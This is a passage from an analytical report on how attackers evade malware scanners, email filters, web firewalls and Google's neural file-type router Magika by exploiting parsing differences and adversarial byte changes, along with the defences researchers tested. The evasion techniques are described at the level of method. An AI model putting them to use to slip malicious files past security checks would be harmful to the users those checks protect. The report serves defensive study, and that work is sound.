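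If anything, the formula overrates the scanner, because it assumes that a file in $S$ has one correct reading. Jana and Shmatikov point out that many specifications are incomplete, so applications also disagree about files that follow the specification.

Even a lenient scanner that accepts anything any application accepts must also extract the same contents as the application. Most of the scanners ignored the checksums in TAR archives, which are numbers used to detect damage. This seemed sensible, since a damaged archive can still contain a virus. In one attack, the unpacking program detected a bad checksum, skipped the damaged part and went on to find the infected file. Scanners that ignored the checksum relied on the damaged part and lost their place in the archive, and 35 of the 36 scanners missed the virus.

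A strict scanner that refused all malformed files would avoid this, but it would block much legitimate software. Jana and Shmatikov cite a finding that up to 68% of Windows programs in circulation don't follow the specification for their format. For PDFs, there was no agreed test of validity.

Applications can differ in very small ways. GNU tar, a standard Linux tool, extracted the contents of one malformed test archive and printed a warning, while 7-Zip could not extract them. File Roller is only a graphical front end for GNU tar, but it also failed because it treated the code that accompanied the warning as an error. Versions of the same program can differ too, so the scanner would need an up-to-date list of what runs on every machine it protects, which the operator of a public mail server cannot compile.

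Even with the list, imitating an application is slow. Of 743 known compatibility bugs between OpenOffice and Microsoft Office, 238 came from the way the two programs process files, and OpenOffice's developers had only one main rival to imitate. A scanner's developers would have to imitate every application that its users might have, including its bugs, and repeat the work after each update. Adding a virus signature is much simpler because all signatures share a format that the scanning engine can already use.

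A scanner's developers may be able to reduce the number of mismatches, but fixing them one at a time has no natural end, and the developers can't tell from their own code how many remain.

Danen (2012), a Red Hat engineer, counted five reported attacks that applied to ClamAV in *Vulnerabilities reported in ClamAV 0.96.4*. ClamAV's maintainers logged them for investigation but noted that the researchers had tested an old version. In *CVE-2012-1458 clamav*, Danen (2012) wrote that nobody yet knew whether the current version had the flaw. Fixed packages for Red Hat's family of Linux systems followed in June and July. The release notes in Debian's *clamav_0.97.5+dfsg-1_i386.changes ACCEPTED into unstable* list repairs for four of the five attacks, but not for the RAR attack that had fooled every scanner.

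### Running every detector that might apply

Jana and Shmatikov suggest a more general repair for chameleon attacks, in which the scanner identifies every type a file could be and processes the file as each of them. In the earlier misrouting calculation, this raises $a$, the share of harmful items that reach the right detector, to 100% for any type the scanner recognises. An attacker who adds a false signature gains nothing unless they also suppress the true one.

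The antivirus company Kaspersky had already discussed a similar flaw on its research site, Securelist, after a researcher named Andrey Bayora reported that a fake header could hide malicious scripts from most scanners. *Magic byte vulnerability* says scanners can get around the problem by searching the entire file for headers and malicious code. It also questions whether the flaw is a real vulnerability, because adding a header technically creates a new variant, and scanners already face repacked variants of old malware every day.

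That comparison has some merit as an argument about priorities, since disguised code was common and a company with limited staff might reasonably deal with it first. But a flaw in type inference can hide every virus whose detection depends on the same parser, while a new variant normally evades the signature for only one virus. Kaspersky was preparing a patch in any case, though it could also be called a new feature, according to Securelist.

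The case against running more detectors starts with the extra false alarms, whose number depends on how much the detectors' mistakes overlap. Suppose a scanner runs ten detectors on every file, each wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary files, and any alarm blocks the file. If all ten flag the same files, the rate stays at 0.1%. If no two ever flag the same file, it reaches 1%. Independent mistakes give

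$$1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 0.996\%,$$

which is almost the maximum. On a mail service that handles a million ordinary attachments a day, the number of wrongly blocked files would rise from 1,000 to nearly 10,000.

Running only the detectors whose types match the file costs much less. Suppose 2% of ordinary files match two types and the rest match one. The first group gets at most twice the usual rate of false alarms, so the overall rate is

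$$0.98 \times 0.1\% + 0.02 \times 0.2\% = 0.102\%,$$

or 1,020 wrongly blocked files a day instead of 1,000. The numbers are invented, but the difference would be large whenever few honest files are ambiguous. Computing costs follow the same pattern, because most files would still go through a single detector.

An attacker can try to make the second method use as much computing power as the first by flooding the scanner with files that match many types. Jana and Shmatikov propose rejecting any file with an abnormally high number of possible types. The scanner can easily check for formats whose signatures sit at a fixed position. Other signatures can occur anywhere in a file, and searching for all of them before the virus scan begins may take too much computing power.

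Running every matching detector also doesn't help when the scanner doesn't know the file type. Jana and Shmatikov tested support for 11 archive formats. Scanners failed to handle between eight and nine of them on average, and the best scanner, Kaspersky, failed to handle five. An attacker can hide a virus in an unsupported archive without a false signature, because no detector will unpack the archive. The repair also doesn't help against most werewolf attacks, because the right detector runs but misreads the file.

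However, this is the strongest repair a central scanner can apply for type confusion between known formats without knowing what software its users have.

### Rewriting files and adding scanners

Traffic normalisers had removed ambiguities in packets by rewriting them, and a scanner could try the same with files. To counter chameleon attacks, it could change a file's extension to match the type it had inferred. Windows normally chooses a program by the extension, so the recipient's computer would then usually treat the file as that type. But users can open any file with any program, and Linux desktops use a file's contents if they don't recognise its extension.

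Normalising a file, which means rewriting its internal structure, would address werewolf attacks, but the scanner has to parse the file first. If it misreads a damaged archive, it may discard the wrong part or preserve the ambiguity. Jana and Shmatikov conclude that normalisation is feasible only for the simplest formats. Their argument is strongest for normalisers that try to keep the original file and correct its errors, because they need a rule for every field that might be wrong.

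A company could also run several complete scanners from different vendors. The results offer some support for this, since the median attack fooled only five of 36 products. If a company picked two at random, the chance that such an attack would fool both is

$$\frac{5}{36} \times \frac{4}{35} \approx 1.6\%.$$

For the TAR attack that fooled 35 scanners, the same calculation gives 94%. The RAR attack would defeat any selection. Different companies had evidently built the same assumptions about some formats into their scanners, so the scanners' failures weren't independent. Jana and Shmatikov add that an attacker may be able to combine several attacks in one file. Multiple scanners therefore protect well against someone who uses one of the less effective attacks, but much less well against someone who tests a file on all the scanners first.

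### Letting the application parse the file

The remaining defences use the recipient's own software instead of imitating it. One is to open each file in a replica, a virtual computer with the same applications as the real one, and watch for harmful behaviour. The replica has to match every configuration on the protected machines and imitate the user, for instance by agreeing to repair a damaged archive. Malware must also be unable to detect that it is running in a test environment. Jana and Shmatikov leave open how to meet all these conditions in a working service.

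Scanners on the recipient's own computer have an advantage because many of them check a file whenever a program opens it. This defeats attacks on archives, because the unpacking program saves the infected file to disk in its ordinary form, where the scanner can examine it. It doesn't help with formats that an application parses in memory. In one test, ClamAV caught a virus after it was extracted from a malformed archive but missed an infected Word document as OpenOffice was opening it.

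An application could close that gap by parsing the file and passing the result to the scanner before using it. But some malicious files attack the parser itself, so scanning after parsing would be too late to stop them. Jana and Shmatikov therefore propose running the parser as a separate part of the application with few privileges, where a file that takes it over can do little damage. Otherwise, the scanner receives exactly what the application is about to use.

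In a simpler version, the scanner and the application share a software library. ClamAV already read one compressed format with a library closely related to the standard program for that format. One attack that fooled 20 of the other scanners and another that fooled 8 did not work on ClamAV. This approach still requires identifying which library each recipient uses and keeping the scanner on the same version.

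Carmony, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Extract Me If You Can*, tested this approach on PDFs, which can contain small JavaScript programs. They found where Adobe Reader's compiled code extracts JavaScript from a document and modified Reader to output the JavaScript. They then gave this output to PJScan, an existing detector that judges PDFs by their JavaScript and normally relies on an open-source parser.

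PJScan detected 68% of malicious files with its original parser, 96% with the parser from Reader 9.5.0, and 94% with the one from Reader 11.0.08. The false alarm rates were 0.18%, 0.32% and 0.20% respectively, or roughly 7, 11 and 7 files, which is too few to show a real difference. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the tests with Reader left out files that Reader could not open, which also gave PJScan cleaner examples to learn from.

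The original parser extracted JavaScript from 1,021 of 1,453 malicious files, or about 70%. PJScan can't judge a file unless the parser extracts JavaScript from it, so an overall detection rate of 68% means it caught about 97% of the files it could judge. With Reader 9.5.0 as the parser, it also caught about 97% of the files that yielded JavaScript. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from parsing, and a better detector could have added at most about two percentage points to the original 68%.

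The modified Reader is more accurate but slower, averaging 3.93 seconds per file compared with 0.05 for the original parser. A service checking a million PDFs a day would need about 46 copies of the modified Reader running constantly, while one copy of the original parser would be enough. Each version of Reader also needs its own extractor, which takes a few hours of manual work. Carmony and colleagues recommend the method for places such as companies, where administrators know which versions people use, but the union argument still applies to everyone else.

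Jana and Shmatikov noted that sharing parsed content would require a standard interface between applications and antivirus products. In 2015 Microsoft introduced an interface close to this. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* explains that any application can submit content through it for any registered antivirus product to check. A program that runs scripts can submit each script just before running it. By then, any disguise must have been removed, because the program needs plain code.

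Microsoft extended the interface to Office macros in 2018. Office logs a running macro's calls to the operating system and to other software. Before the macro does something risky, such as starting another program, Office pauses it and sends the log to the antivirus product. If the product classifies the behaviour as malicious, Office stops the macro and shuts down the session. The antivirus product no longer has to find the macro in the document or interpret its code, because Office has done both.

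This protection has gaps. By default, Office doesn't scan macros if the document is in a trusted location, a trusted publisher has signed them, or the user has enabled all macros. Administrators can remove these exceptions, though this may reduce speed. Attackers also turned to XLM, an older macro language that Excel still supports but the interface didn't cover at the time. Microsoft says several criminal groups switched to it from the usual macro language after the 2018 change. The interface now covers XLM, but Microsoft says it doesn't support Python or Perl.

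## Ambiguous files, email and web firewalls, 2013–2026

Jana and Shmatikov tested only malware scanners in 2012, but researchers have since found the same problems in email services, web firewalls and the libraries that unpack archives. This makes the problems harder to blame on careless antivirus vendors. Criminals have also exploited these problems, most visibly by sending polyglots.

### Four kinds of polyglot

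Ange Albertini, a malware analyst who has worked at Symantec, Avira and Google, catalogued the ways in which one file can be valid in two formats. Koch and colleagues use his four kinds:

- In a stack, one file follows the end of the other.
- In a parasite, one file sits inside a comment in the other.
- In a zipper, each file sits inside the other's comments.
- In a cavity, one file occupies padding that the other format ignores.

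All four work because programs ignore parts of a file. A picture viewer may stop reading where the picture ends, while ZIP software traditionally starts at the end of a file and works backwards, as heise online's *Archive abysses* explains. If an archive is added to the end of a picture, the viewer displays the picture, the ZIP software opens the archive, and neither reports an error.

The spare space usually has a legitimate purpose. In *Mitra and Mocky*, Albertini mentions disc images, whose format begins with empty sectors. People use those sectors to make a single file that can start a computer from either a CD or a USB stick. The MP3 format originally had no space for information such as a song's title, so users unofficially added a footer. Albertini concludes that "you can't have an extensible format that can't be abused".

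A digital signature covers a file's bytes but not how a program interprets them, so it can't establish which format is the right one. Koch and colleagues describe a 2012 demonstration by Dan-Sabin Popescu, in which a victim signs a payment order that opens as a PDF. The same file is also an image showing a much larger payment. The attacker changes only the file's extension, so the bank opens the file as an image and the signature is still valid.

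### Polyglots in real attacks

In *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files*, the published version of the polyglot study, Koch, Oesch and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first survey of criminal use of polyglot files. Between November 2022 and January 2023, they searched security reports for terms such as "polyglot" and "combined". They found 15 attacks that relied on polyglots and obtained 30 of the files. They left out the many cases in which a picture carried encrypted instructions that only the malware could read, because such a file is valid in only one format.

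Of the 30 files, 16 looked like images. Fifteen hid an HTML application, a web page that Windows runs as a program without a browser's usual restrictions, and ten hid code for web servers. The survey could include only files that someone had caught and written about, so it shows what criminals have used but not how often. Stacks and parasites were the usual methods. Zippers need two formats that both allow suitable comments, and few formats do.

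Kaspersky's *A dangerous matryoshka* describes a case documented by JPCERT, Japan's computer emergency response centre, that closely matches the routing failure. The file began with PDF data and most scanners identified it as a PDF, but it had a Word extension and opened in Office as a document with malicious macros. The scanners therefore analysed a harmless PDF and did not examine the part containing the macros as a Word file.

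In another case, the group Head Mare sent an attachment that looked like a ZIP file but was a Windows program with a small archive added to the end. The archive contained a shortcut disguised as a PDF, and clicking the shortcut ran the attachment as a program.

There is some evidence that commercial products handle such files badly. Koch and colleagues cite a 2020 test by Bridges and colleagues in which four leading products missed all 199 malicious files that were both a JPEG image and a Java program. They suspect that the products identified the files as images and never examined the Java code, but they couldn't inspect the products to confirm this.

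### Detecting polyglots as a class

Koch and colleagues then tried to build a detector that recognises polyglots whether or not they are malicious. They collected harmless files in 13 formats from GitHub and combined them into 32 types of polyglot, imitating the combinations in their survey. They kept the files used in the test polyglots out of the training data so that a model could not simply learn to recognise particular files with something added.

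The PolyConv model adapts MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. MalConv processes bytes in blocks of 512, while PolyConv uses overlapping windows of 16 bytes, which helps it detect a very short script inside a large file. One version of PolyConv decides whether a file is a polyglot, and another names every format in it. The table compares both versions with existing tools by F1 score.

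| Method | Is the file a polyglot? | Which formats does it contain? |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing tool | 93.32% (polyfile) | 83.74% (polydet) |
| PolyConv | 99.20% | 99.47% |
| Calling every file a polyglot | 97.7% (calculated) | – |

The last row is there because the test data was so lopsided. It contained 213,109 polyglots and only 9,975 ordinary files, so polyglots made up 95.5% of the total. A tool that called everything a polyglot would find all of them and be right 95.5% of the time, which gives

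$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.955 \times 1}{0.955 + 1} \approx 97.7\%.$$

That useless tool would beat polyfile, which mostly erred by missing polyglots. Unlike this test data, real traffic is mostly ordinary files, so false alarms matter more there. An F1 score of 99.20% on this data could mean anything from no false alarms to about 3,400, or 34% of the ordinary files. The true figure may well be near the bottom of that range. PolyConv scored 0.99998 out of 1 on a measure of how well it ranks polyglots above ordinary files, so an operator could probably find a setting with few false alarms, but would have to test it on ordinary traffic to know.

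Most of the improvement seems to come from training on polyglots rather than from the new design, because MalConv scored 0.99989 on the same ranking measure after training on the same data. *Toward the Detection of Polyglot Files* (Koch, Oesch and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reported that its best models detected about 95% of polyglots, on a different dataset.

PolyConv's training data included no modern Office documents, which often carry malware, and Koch and colleagues don't guarantee that it will work on formats it hasn't learned. PolyConv can also miss the second file if the first is larger than the model's input. The existing tools scored low at naming formats partly because several of them share a library that labels both JavaScript and PowerShell scripts as plain text. A router that relied on that label could send a working script to the same detector as a harmless log file.

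### Email attachments

An email travels as one block of text. MIME, the standard that allows attachments, uses marker lines to divide the text into parts, labels each part with a type and encodes files as ordinary characters. A filter has to separate the parts, read their labels and decode the files before it can scan an attachment. The recipient's mail program later does the same work with different code, and its results can differ from the filter's on what the attachments are, or whether there are any.

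Certego's *BadEpilogue* (2016) reports that several spam campaigns exploited this from May 2016, hiding malicious attachments in a region of the message where content filters missed them. A few of the most common mail programs and webmail services handled the region differently.

*Inbox Invasion* (Black Hat Asia, 2025) summarises the first systematic test, which Jiahe Zhang, Jianjun Chen and colleagues published in 2024. They built a tool, MIMEminer, to find messages that a filter and a mail program would read differently. They used it on 16 filters, including those of Gmail and iCloud, and seven mail programs, including Outlook and Thunderbird, and found 19 new evasion methods. Each filter and mail program was affected by at least one of them. Google, Apple, Coremail and Tencent acknowledged the reports, as did the developers of the open-source tools Amavis and Perl MIME-tools.

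Similar bugs turn up one at a time in ordinary maintenance. Rapid7 (2024) lists one in the mail server Exim, which misread attachment names that ran over several lines. Even if an administrator had set Exim to block programs by their extension, it could still have delivered one.

A filter can also fail by not fully inspecting an email attached to another email. IRONSCALES's *The Attachment Inside the Attachment* describes a phishing email from April 2026 whose main payload was another email, sent as an attachment. IRONSCALES, which sells email security, says that many gateways do not fully examine nested messages. Gateways can't simply block these messages, because forwarded messages and delivery failure notices use the same structure.

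Chen later proposed a repair. Chen (2026), in *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery*, sets out one main requirement. Let $D(m)$ be the set of attachments that the filter extracts from message $m$ and scans, and let $V_c(m)$ be the set that mail program $c$ would offer to its user. For all the mail programs that a service supports, the filter should ensure that

$$\bigcup_c V_c(m) \subseteq D(m).$$

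This is the same union of parsers that Jana and Shmatikov had considered impractical to imitate, but Chen adds a fallback for a service that isn't confident it has covered every plausible reading: it must reject the message, quarantine it or make it safe.

In practice the filter would parse each message twice, once strictly by the standard and once as leniently as common mail programs do, and scan everything that either parse produced. If the two sets of attachments differed, the message would normally go to quarantine even if the scans found nothing. The filter therefore only has to detect that a message can be read in more than one way, without reproducing every mail program's mistakes. It would still miss an attachment if its two parses agreed but the recipient's program read the message in a third way.

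The proposal is a draft by a single researcher, Chen, who submitted it to the IETF in March 2026. It is set to expire on 13 September and includes no measurements of the attacks it would stop or the legitimate messages it would delay.

### Web application firewalls

A web application firewall sits in front of a website and inspects each request that visitors send, such as a completed form. It splits the request into fields and compares them with rules that describe known attacks. The website's own software, usually built on a framework such as Flask or Express, then splits the request again. Both use the request's Content-Type header to determine which format to parse.

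*WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) tested five firewalls with seven frameworks. The researchers began with simple attacks that all five firewalls blocked. A fuzzer then altered the rest of each request, mainly the headers and the punctuation that separates fields, but left the attack itself unchanged. A test counted as a success only if the firewall let the request through and the framework then recovered the attack intact. The researchers say that without the second condition, they could have wrongly counted more than half of the altered requests as successes, because most firewalls let through requests they can't parse.

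A firewall designed to pass requests it can't read detects none of the attacks in them, just as a layered filter misses attacks in misrouted items that no detector checks.

Akhavani and colleagues narrowed 373,670 requests to 1,207 that got past a firewall with the fewest possible changes. Of these, 557 used JSON, 351 used multipart (the form format that allows file uploads) and 299 used XML. Many are near-duplicates that differ by a single character, so the 24 classes the researchers sorted them into better indicate the number of distinct flaws.

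According to the paper's abstract, the bypasses worked against all five firewalls, but the results include none against Amazon's. The other four were Cloudflare, Google Cloud Armor, Microsoft Azure and the open-source ModSecurity. Akhavani and colleagues take Amazon's result as evidence that a firewall can avoid the problem by parsing properly. That is plausible, though a few hours of fuzzing can't rule out a bypass.

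They also checked whether an attacker could choose the format. A site whose forms use a simple format may still be exposed to attacks that depend on multipart, because its framework may accept both. The researchers took 100 password-reset pages from popular sites and discarded about half for practical reasons. More than two-thirds of the remaining sites used the simple format. When they resubmitted those requests as multipart, more than 90% of the sites gave the same response.

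The abstract presents this as a finding about websites in general, but a test of about 50 pages can't support that. The test also used email addresses that didn't exist, and some sites may give the same reply to any reset request, including one they failed to parse. Still, the result makes it risky for site owners to assume that their site will reject a format it doesn't use.

Google classed the report as a high-priority vulnerability and paid a bounty. Cloudflare confirmed the bypasses and said it was working on a fix. ModSecurity also acknowledged them. Microsoft acknowledged the bypasses in its default rule set at the time, which it was already replacing with one that addresses them.

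As a fix, the researchers built HTTP-Normalizer, which processes multipart requests before they reach the firewall. It parses each request strictly, stores the result in a data structure that cannot represent malformed or obsolete elements, and writes a new request from that structure. It rejects any request it can't parse, which avoids the guesswork that had made Jana and Shmatikov doubt normalisers.

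The researchers tried it on 63 of the multipart bypasses. It rejected 55 and rewrote eight, and Cloudflare's firewall then blocked all eight. It also accepted every valid request in a set drawn from three other projects' test suites. These are good results for a prototype, but the researchers didn't run their fuzzer against it. They argued that the firewall would stop anything outside the list of known bypasses. That argument has a gap, because the firewall now receives rewritten requests that weren't in the original tests. They also didn't measure how many requests from real visitors the prototype would reject.

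### Archive readers

The ZIP format is used for modern Office documents, Android apps and Java programs as well as archives. A ZIP file has a directory at the end that lists its contents, and each item also has its own header. When the directory and a header disagree, the software reading the file has to use one or the other, and the specification is too imprecise to settle every case.

*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (Yufan You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 ZIP readers written in 19 programming languages. The researchers' fuzzer, ZipDiff, altered archives and gave each one to all 50 readers to find differences in what they extracted. The researchers sorted the differences into 14 types, ten of them new. They then built sample archives for each type and tested every pair of readers. Of the 1,225 pairs, 1,221 disagreed about at least one type.

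A filter and a recipient that use different ZIP readers will almost certainly interpret at least some malformed archives differently. Some of these differences, though not all, allow attacks. You et al. used them to get files past secure email gateways, change what an Office document appears to contain, impersonate extensions for the code editor VS Code, and alter signed Java archives without failing the signature check in Spring Boot, a Java framework. Gmail, Coremail and Zoho paid bounties, and the reports led to public vulnerability entries for Go, LibreOffice and Spring Boot.

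The researchers proposed seven mitigations, but the problem persists. OPSWAT's *Into the Breach* says that the Zombie ZIP technique, published in early 2026, gets past 98% of antivirus engines by making an archive's declared structure differ from its contents. OPSWAT sells security products. The figure matters only to the extent that real software can still open such archives.

### What each repair breaks

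Rejecting ambiguous input is the most dependable repair, because the filter doesn't have to work out which reading is right. According to Corgea's *Mishandling of corrupt central directory record in archive/zip*, the ZIP library in the programming language Go used to read certain invalid files differently from most other software and now rejects them.

Strict file readers cause problems for people with old or unusual files. Alpha-Omega (2025), a project that funds open-source security, reviewed a series of ZIP and TAR vulnerabilities in Python and its package index. Some of the ambiguity came from old but legitimate features, such as adding entries to the end of an existing archive or storing two entries with the same name. A strict reader rejects an archive made that way decades ago, even though nothing is wrong with it.

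Blocking legitimate files is easiest to accept when the sender is a program under active development. A developer whose package upload fails gets an error message and can rebuild the package. An email from an office's ageing scanner may disappear into quarantine, and neither the sender nor the recipient may know why. Chen recommends starting with a filter that only logs ambiguous messages, then quarantining some, and rejecting only the kinds that have caused few false alarms. His draft also requires limits on size and nesting, and messages that exceed them are held back, which would include some large but legitimate attachments.

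Vendors sometimes decide that rejecting suspect files would cause too much disruption. Koch and colleagues describe a flaw that let attackers add data to a signed Windows program without invalidating its digital signature. Microsoft created an option to reject such files but left it off by default, presumably because legitimate programs also store data there. A stricter rule would require every format to put its identifying bytes at the same fixed position, so that no file could carry those of two formats. Koch and colleagues consider this impractical because it would break an enormous number of existing files, including ZIP archives and medical scans.

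Rewriting suits files whose useful content is easy to separate from everything else. Koch and colleagues' image tool, ImSan, loads an image and writes a new file containing only what is needed to display it. ImSan disarmed all 392 image polyglots in a test that the researchers checked by hand, while a set of hand-written rules for spotting extra content in images found only 82% of polyglots.

Rewriting an image preserves the picture but may remove the date, location, caption or copyright notice stored with it. It also invalidates any digital signature on the original bytes, which makes it a poor choice for contracts and signed software. A program can't be cleaned this way, since its active content is the reason for sending it. The rewriting tool has to open hostile files, so Koch and colleagues advise running ImSan in isolation. Chen is more wary of rewriting email, because a repair that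 guesses at a message's structure can create a new security problem.

Detecting polyglots as a class disrupts legitimate use the least if the filter uses the result only to choose which detectors to run. Blocking every polyglot would stop disc images that can boot from either a CD or a USB stick, and the files that some pathologists use so that older software can open their microscope slides. That would be acceptable for an upload service that takes only holiday photos, but not for a hospital.

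Koch and colleagues recommend rewriting files wherever a tool can do it reliably and using a trained detector for the remaining formats. That detector would be a learned file sorter, which attackers can also fool, as Nasr and colleagues showed with Gmail's.

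## Gmail's machine-learned file sorter, 2024–2025

Gmail has several specialised malware detectors, so it needs a router to choose which of them examines each attachment. In February 2024 Google published Magika, a neural network that does this for Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites and downloads. The release included the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone could run an exact copy. In October 2025 researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, several of whom had helped build Magika, reported that changing a few bytes of a file usually made the network misidentify the file's type. They also designed a defence, which Gmail now uses.

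### What Magika reads

The version of Magika that Fratantonio and colleagues describe reads 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file. It ignores the rest, so a large video takes about as long to classify as a short script. From these 1,536 bytes, the network calculates a probability for each of 113 file types, 70 of them binary and 43 text. Each type has its own threshold, which the developers set so that about 99% of the files given that label would be of that type. If no type reaches its threshold, Magika returns a generic label, either plain text or unknown.

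Fratantonio and colleagues trained the network on 24 million files from VirusTotal and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They left out any VirusTotal file that an antivirus product had flagged as malicious, because malware is more likely to disguise its type. This kept mislabelled files out of the training data. But they built the test set the same way, so Magika's accuracy scores are weak evidence of how well it identifies files designed to confuse it.

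On 1.2 million test files, Magika had an average F1 score of 99%, while the best older tool averaged 88% on the types it supported. Magika's lead was 4 percentage points for binary formats and 22 for text formats. On PowerShell scripts, for example, the `file` command scored 1% and Magika scored 99%. Magika was slower, taking 5.77 milliseconds per file on one processor compared with 0.75 for `file`.

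Google also reported gains on real traffic, which amounts to hundreds of billions of files a week. In their launch announcement, Fratantonio and colleagues reported a 50% improvement in accuracy over Google's hand-written rules. That figure is hard to interpret, because the announcement doesn't explain how Google measured accuracy, and Nasr and colleagues give 12% instead. More concretely, Google's specialised document scanners could examine 11% more files, and the share of files that Google couldn't identify fell to 3%.

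In their paper on Magika, published later in 2024, Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that the tool sends several million files a day to Microsoft Office scanners that would otherwise have missed them. These are less than 0.1% of the files Google sorts, so they would barely change an average over all traffic, but scanning them is a large improvement for a company trying to stop malicious documents.

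*A first look at Magika* (2024), a blog post written a few days after the release, questioned the benchmark because its test files seemed to come only from formats that Magika had learned. The scores therefore didn't show how often it would mislabel other formats. The blogger tried a few unfamiliar files and got confident wrong answers, including an MPEG video identified as an icon, but called this evidence anecdotal. Fratantonio and colleagues had trained the network to answer "unknown" partly by showing it random bytes, but a real file in an unfamiliar format has structure and may look more like a known format than like noise. Confident wrong answers also don't count towards the 3% of unidentified files.

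Magika gives each file only one label, so it can't report every format in a polyglot. Fratantonio and colleagues list this limitation in Magika's documentation. They suggest that users could look at the most likely types instead, but they hadn't tested how well this works.

### A known risk

In the original paper, Fratantonio and colleagues warned that attackers might fool Magika with small changes to a file that made the network infer the wrong type, and that attackers could study the network closely because it was public. The researchers thought it might be hard to make such changes automatically without breaking the file, but said that "significant work is required" to make the approach resilient. The launch announcement listed attackers' attempts to confuse hand-written rules among the reasons for building Magika, but didn't mention that attackers could try to confuse a neural network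 too.

Gmail adopted Magika alongside its older file sorters because Magika was more accurate on many important file types. For those types, Gmail then depended on a network that nobody had made robust. Nasr and colleagues suspect that this is common. A component that is good enough for general use, and comes with a warning, can still be used in a security system where the warning matters.

### How few bytes it took

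An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although the input is still what it was. In the best-known cases, a picture looks unchanged to a person but an image classifier gives it the wrong label. For a router, let $r(x)$ be the type it assigns to file $x$, let $c(x)$ be what the recipient's application does with the file, and let $d(x, x')$ be the number of bytes in which two files differ. The attacker is looking for

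$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(x') \neq r(x) \;\text{ and }\; c(x') = c(x).$$

The two conditions restate the definition of evasion that Fratantonio and colleagues had used: the label is wrong, but the file still works.

Nasr and colleagues first ignored the second condition to find out how fragile the network was by itself. They took ten files of each of the 113 types, 1,130 in all. Changing five bytes per file was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of them, and changing ten made it misclassify nearly all. More than half of the binary files needed fewer than three changed bytes.

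The researchers then required each altered file to remain valid and keep its original function. They tested seven formats often used to send malware: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, Linux programs, PNG images and JavaScript. The attack eventually succeeded on every file type, and 90% of attempts succeeded by changing 13 bytes or fewer. Office files needed the most changes. The researchers confirmed that the malware still worked in the files from their Gmail demonstration, but for the other files they showed only that the format was still valid.

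Thirteen bytes is a tiny fraction of a file of several megabytes, but about 0.8% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads. Attacks on other kinds of model have to change a similar proportion of the input. The small input makes Magika fast, but it also lets an attacker ignore most of the file.

The number of bytes an attacker must change is an imperfect measure of how difficult an attack is. An altered photograph has to look normal to a person, which limits how much an attacker can change. Malware has no such limit, because nobody inspects a program's bytes and the malware is just as harmful with 1,000 of them altered if it still runs. Nasr and colleagues still counted bytes because needing to change so few shows how vulnerable the network is, and because the count helped them compare defences.

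The earlier misrouting calculation used an invented figure of 10% for a router's accuracy under attack, which is close to what Nasr and colleagues measured. The effect on Gmail's overall detection was probably smaller, because Magika wasn't Gmail's only router and a wrong label doesn't always lead to the wrong detector. For example, a Word file labelled as Excel may still go to an Office scanner.

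### One malicious PDF

The researchers also tried the attack on Gmail itself, with the Gmail team's permission. They sent one altered malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it.

Gmail's rules on file extensions limited this attack. Gmail refuses a file whose name ends in `.exe` before Magika examines it, and appears to send any file ending in `.pdf` to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's result. The attack therefore worked only on attachments without their usual extension, which are less likely to open. The PDF opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on some other systems the recipient might have to add the extension first.

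Gmail's PDF scanner examines a file if either its name or its contents indicate a PDF. This rule resembles the fix that Jana and Shmatikov proposed in 2012, which was to run every detector that might apply. To avoid the scanner, an attacker has to disguise both the name and the contents, and a file without a PDF name is less convincing to the victim. This simple rule may have protected Gmail's users more than the network's accuracy did.

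A single delivered email can't establish a success rate, and neither could the blind test on Gmail in 2012. Nasr and colleagues also don't report what happened to the same PDF without the changes. They say the PDF scanner would have caught it, but a reader can't be sure without that comparison. The tests on the network are much stronger evidence than the demonstration, but the demonstration shows that Magika's mistakes could matter in the full system, despite the other checks.

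### Keeping the working copy private

At the time, Gmail ran the same weights that Google had published, so an attacker could test files on an exact copy and send only the ones that worked. Running a different, private network in Gmail would prevent this, but an attacker could respond with a transfer attack, which involves training substitute networks and finding files that fool them. Google had published the architecture and the training method, and similar training files are easy to collect. Networks trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes, so a file that fools the substitutes may also fool the private network.

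Nasr and colleagues tested five ways of making the private network different, always assuming that the attacker knew which method Google had chosen.

| Defence | How transfer attacks did | Accuracy on ordinary files |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a different random start | 35% success with 10 changed bytes and one substitute; nearly as good as a direct attack with many substitutes | About the same |
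| Use a different architecture | Worse than after retraining with one substitute; better with a varied set | About the same |
| Keep secret which bytes the network reads | Much worse with one substitute; above 90% with a large set | About the same |
| Train on altered files | Close to 100% once the attacker changed more bytes than the training covered | 97% when training covered 10 bytes; below 90% for 15 |
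| Make the public network respond differently from the private one | Worse with no extra substitutes; better as the attacker trained more | About the same |

Retraining helped more than one might expect against a casual attacker, since the success rate at ten bytes had been about 90% with the public weights. But a change that fools many substitute models usually exploits something they have all learned about file types, and the private network has probably learned it too.

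The third defence hides the preprocessing steps that turn a file into the network's input. The private network still read 1,536 bytes in three pieces, but from slightly different places. The attackers trained up to 4,096 substitutes with different guesses about those places. A guess didn't have to be exact, because pieces that start a few bytes apart contain mostly the same data. Attackers who first sent test files to narrow down the possibilities needed fewer substitutes.

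Adversarial training, the fourth defence, is the most successful general method in the research literature. The defender makes altered files during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Of the five defences, only adversarial training clearly harmed accuracy on ordinary files, which fell from 99% to 97%. On 100 billion files a week, that drop would mean about two billion more wrong labels, though the real number would depend on the mix of files, since the test set contained equal numbers of each type. Gmail would get protection against changes of up to ten bytes, but an attacker could change more.

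The fifth defence, similarity unpairing, changes the public network instead of the private one. A transfer attack depends on the two networks' gradients, which describe how much each byte affects the result. Starting from the private network, the defender briefly trains a public version to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \, C,$$

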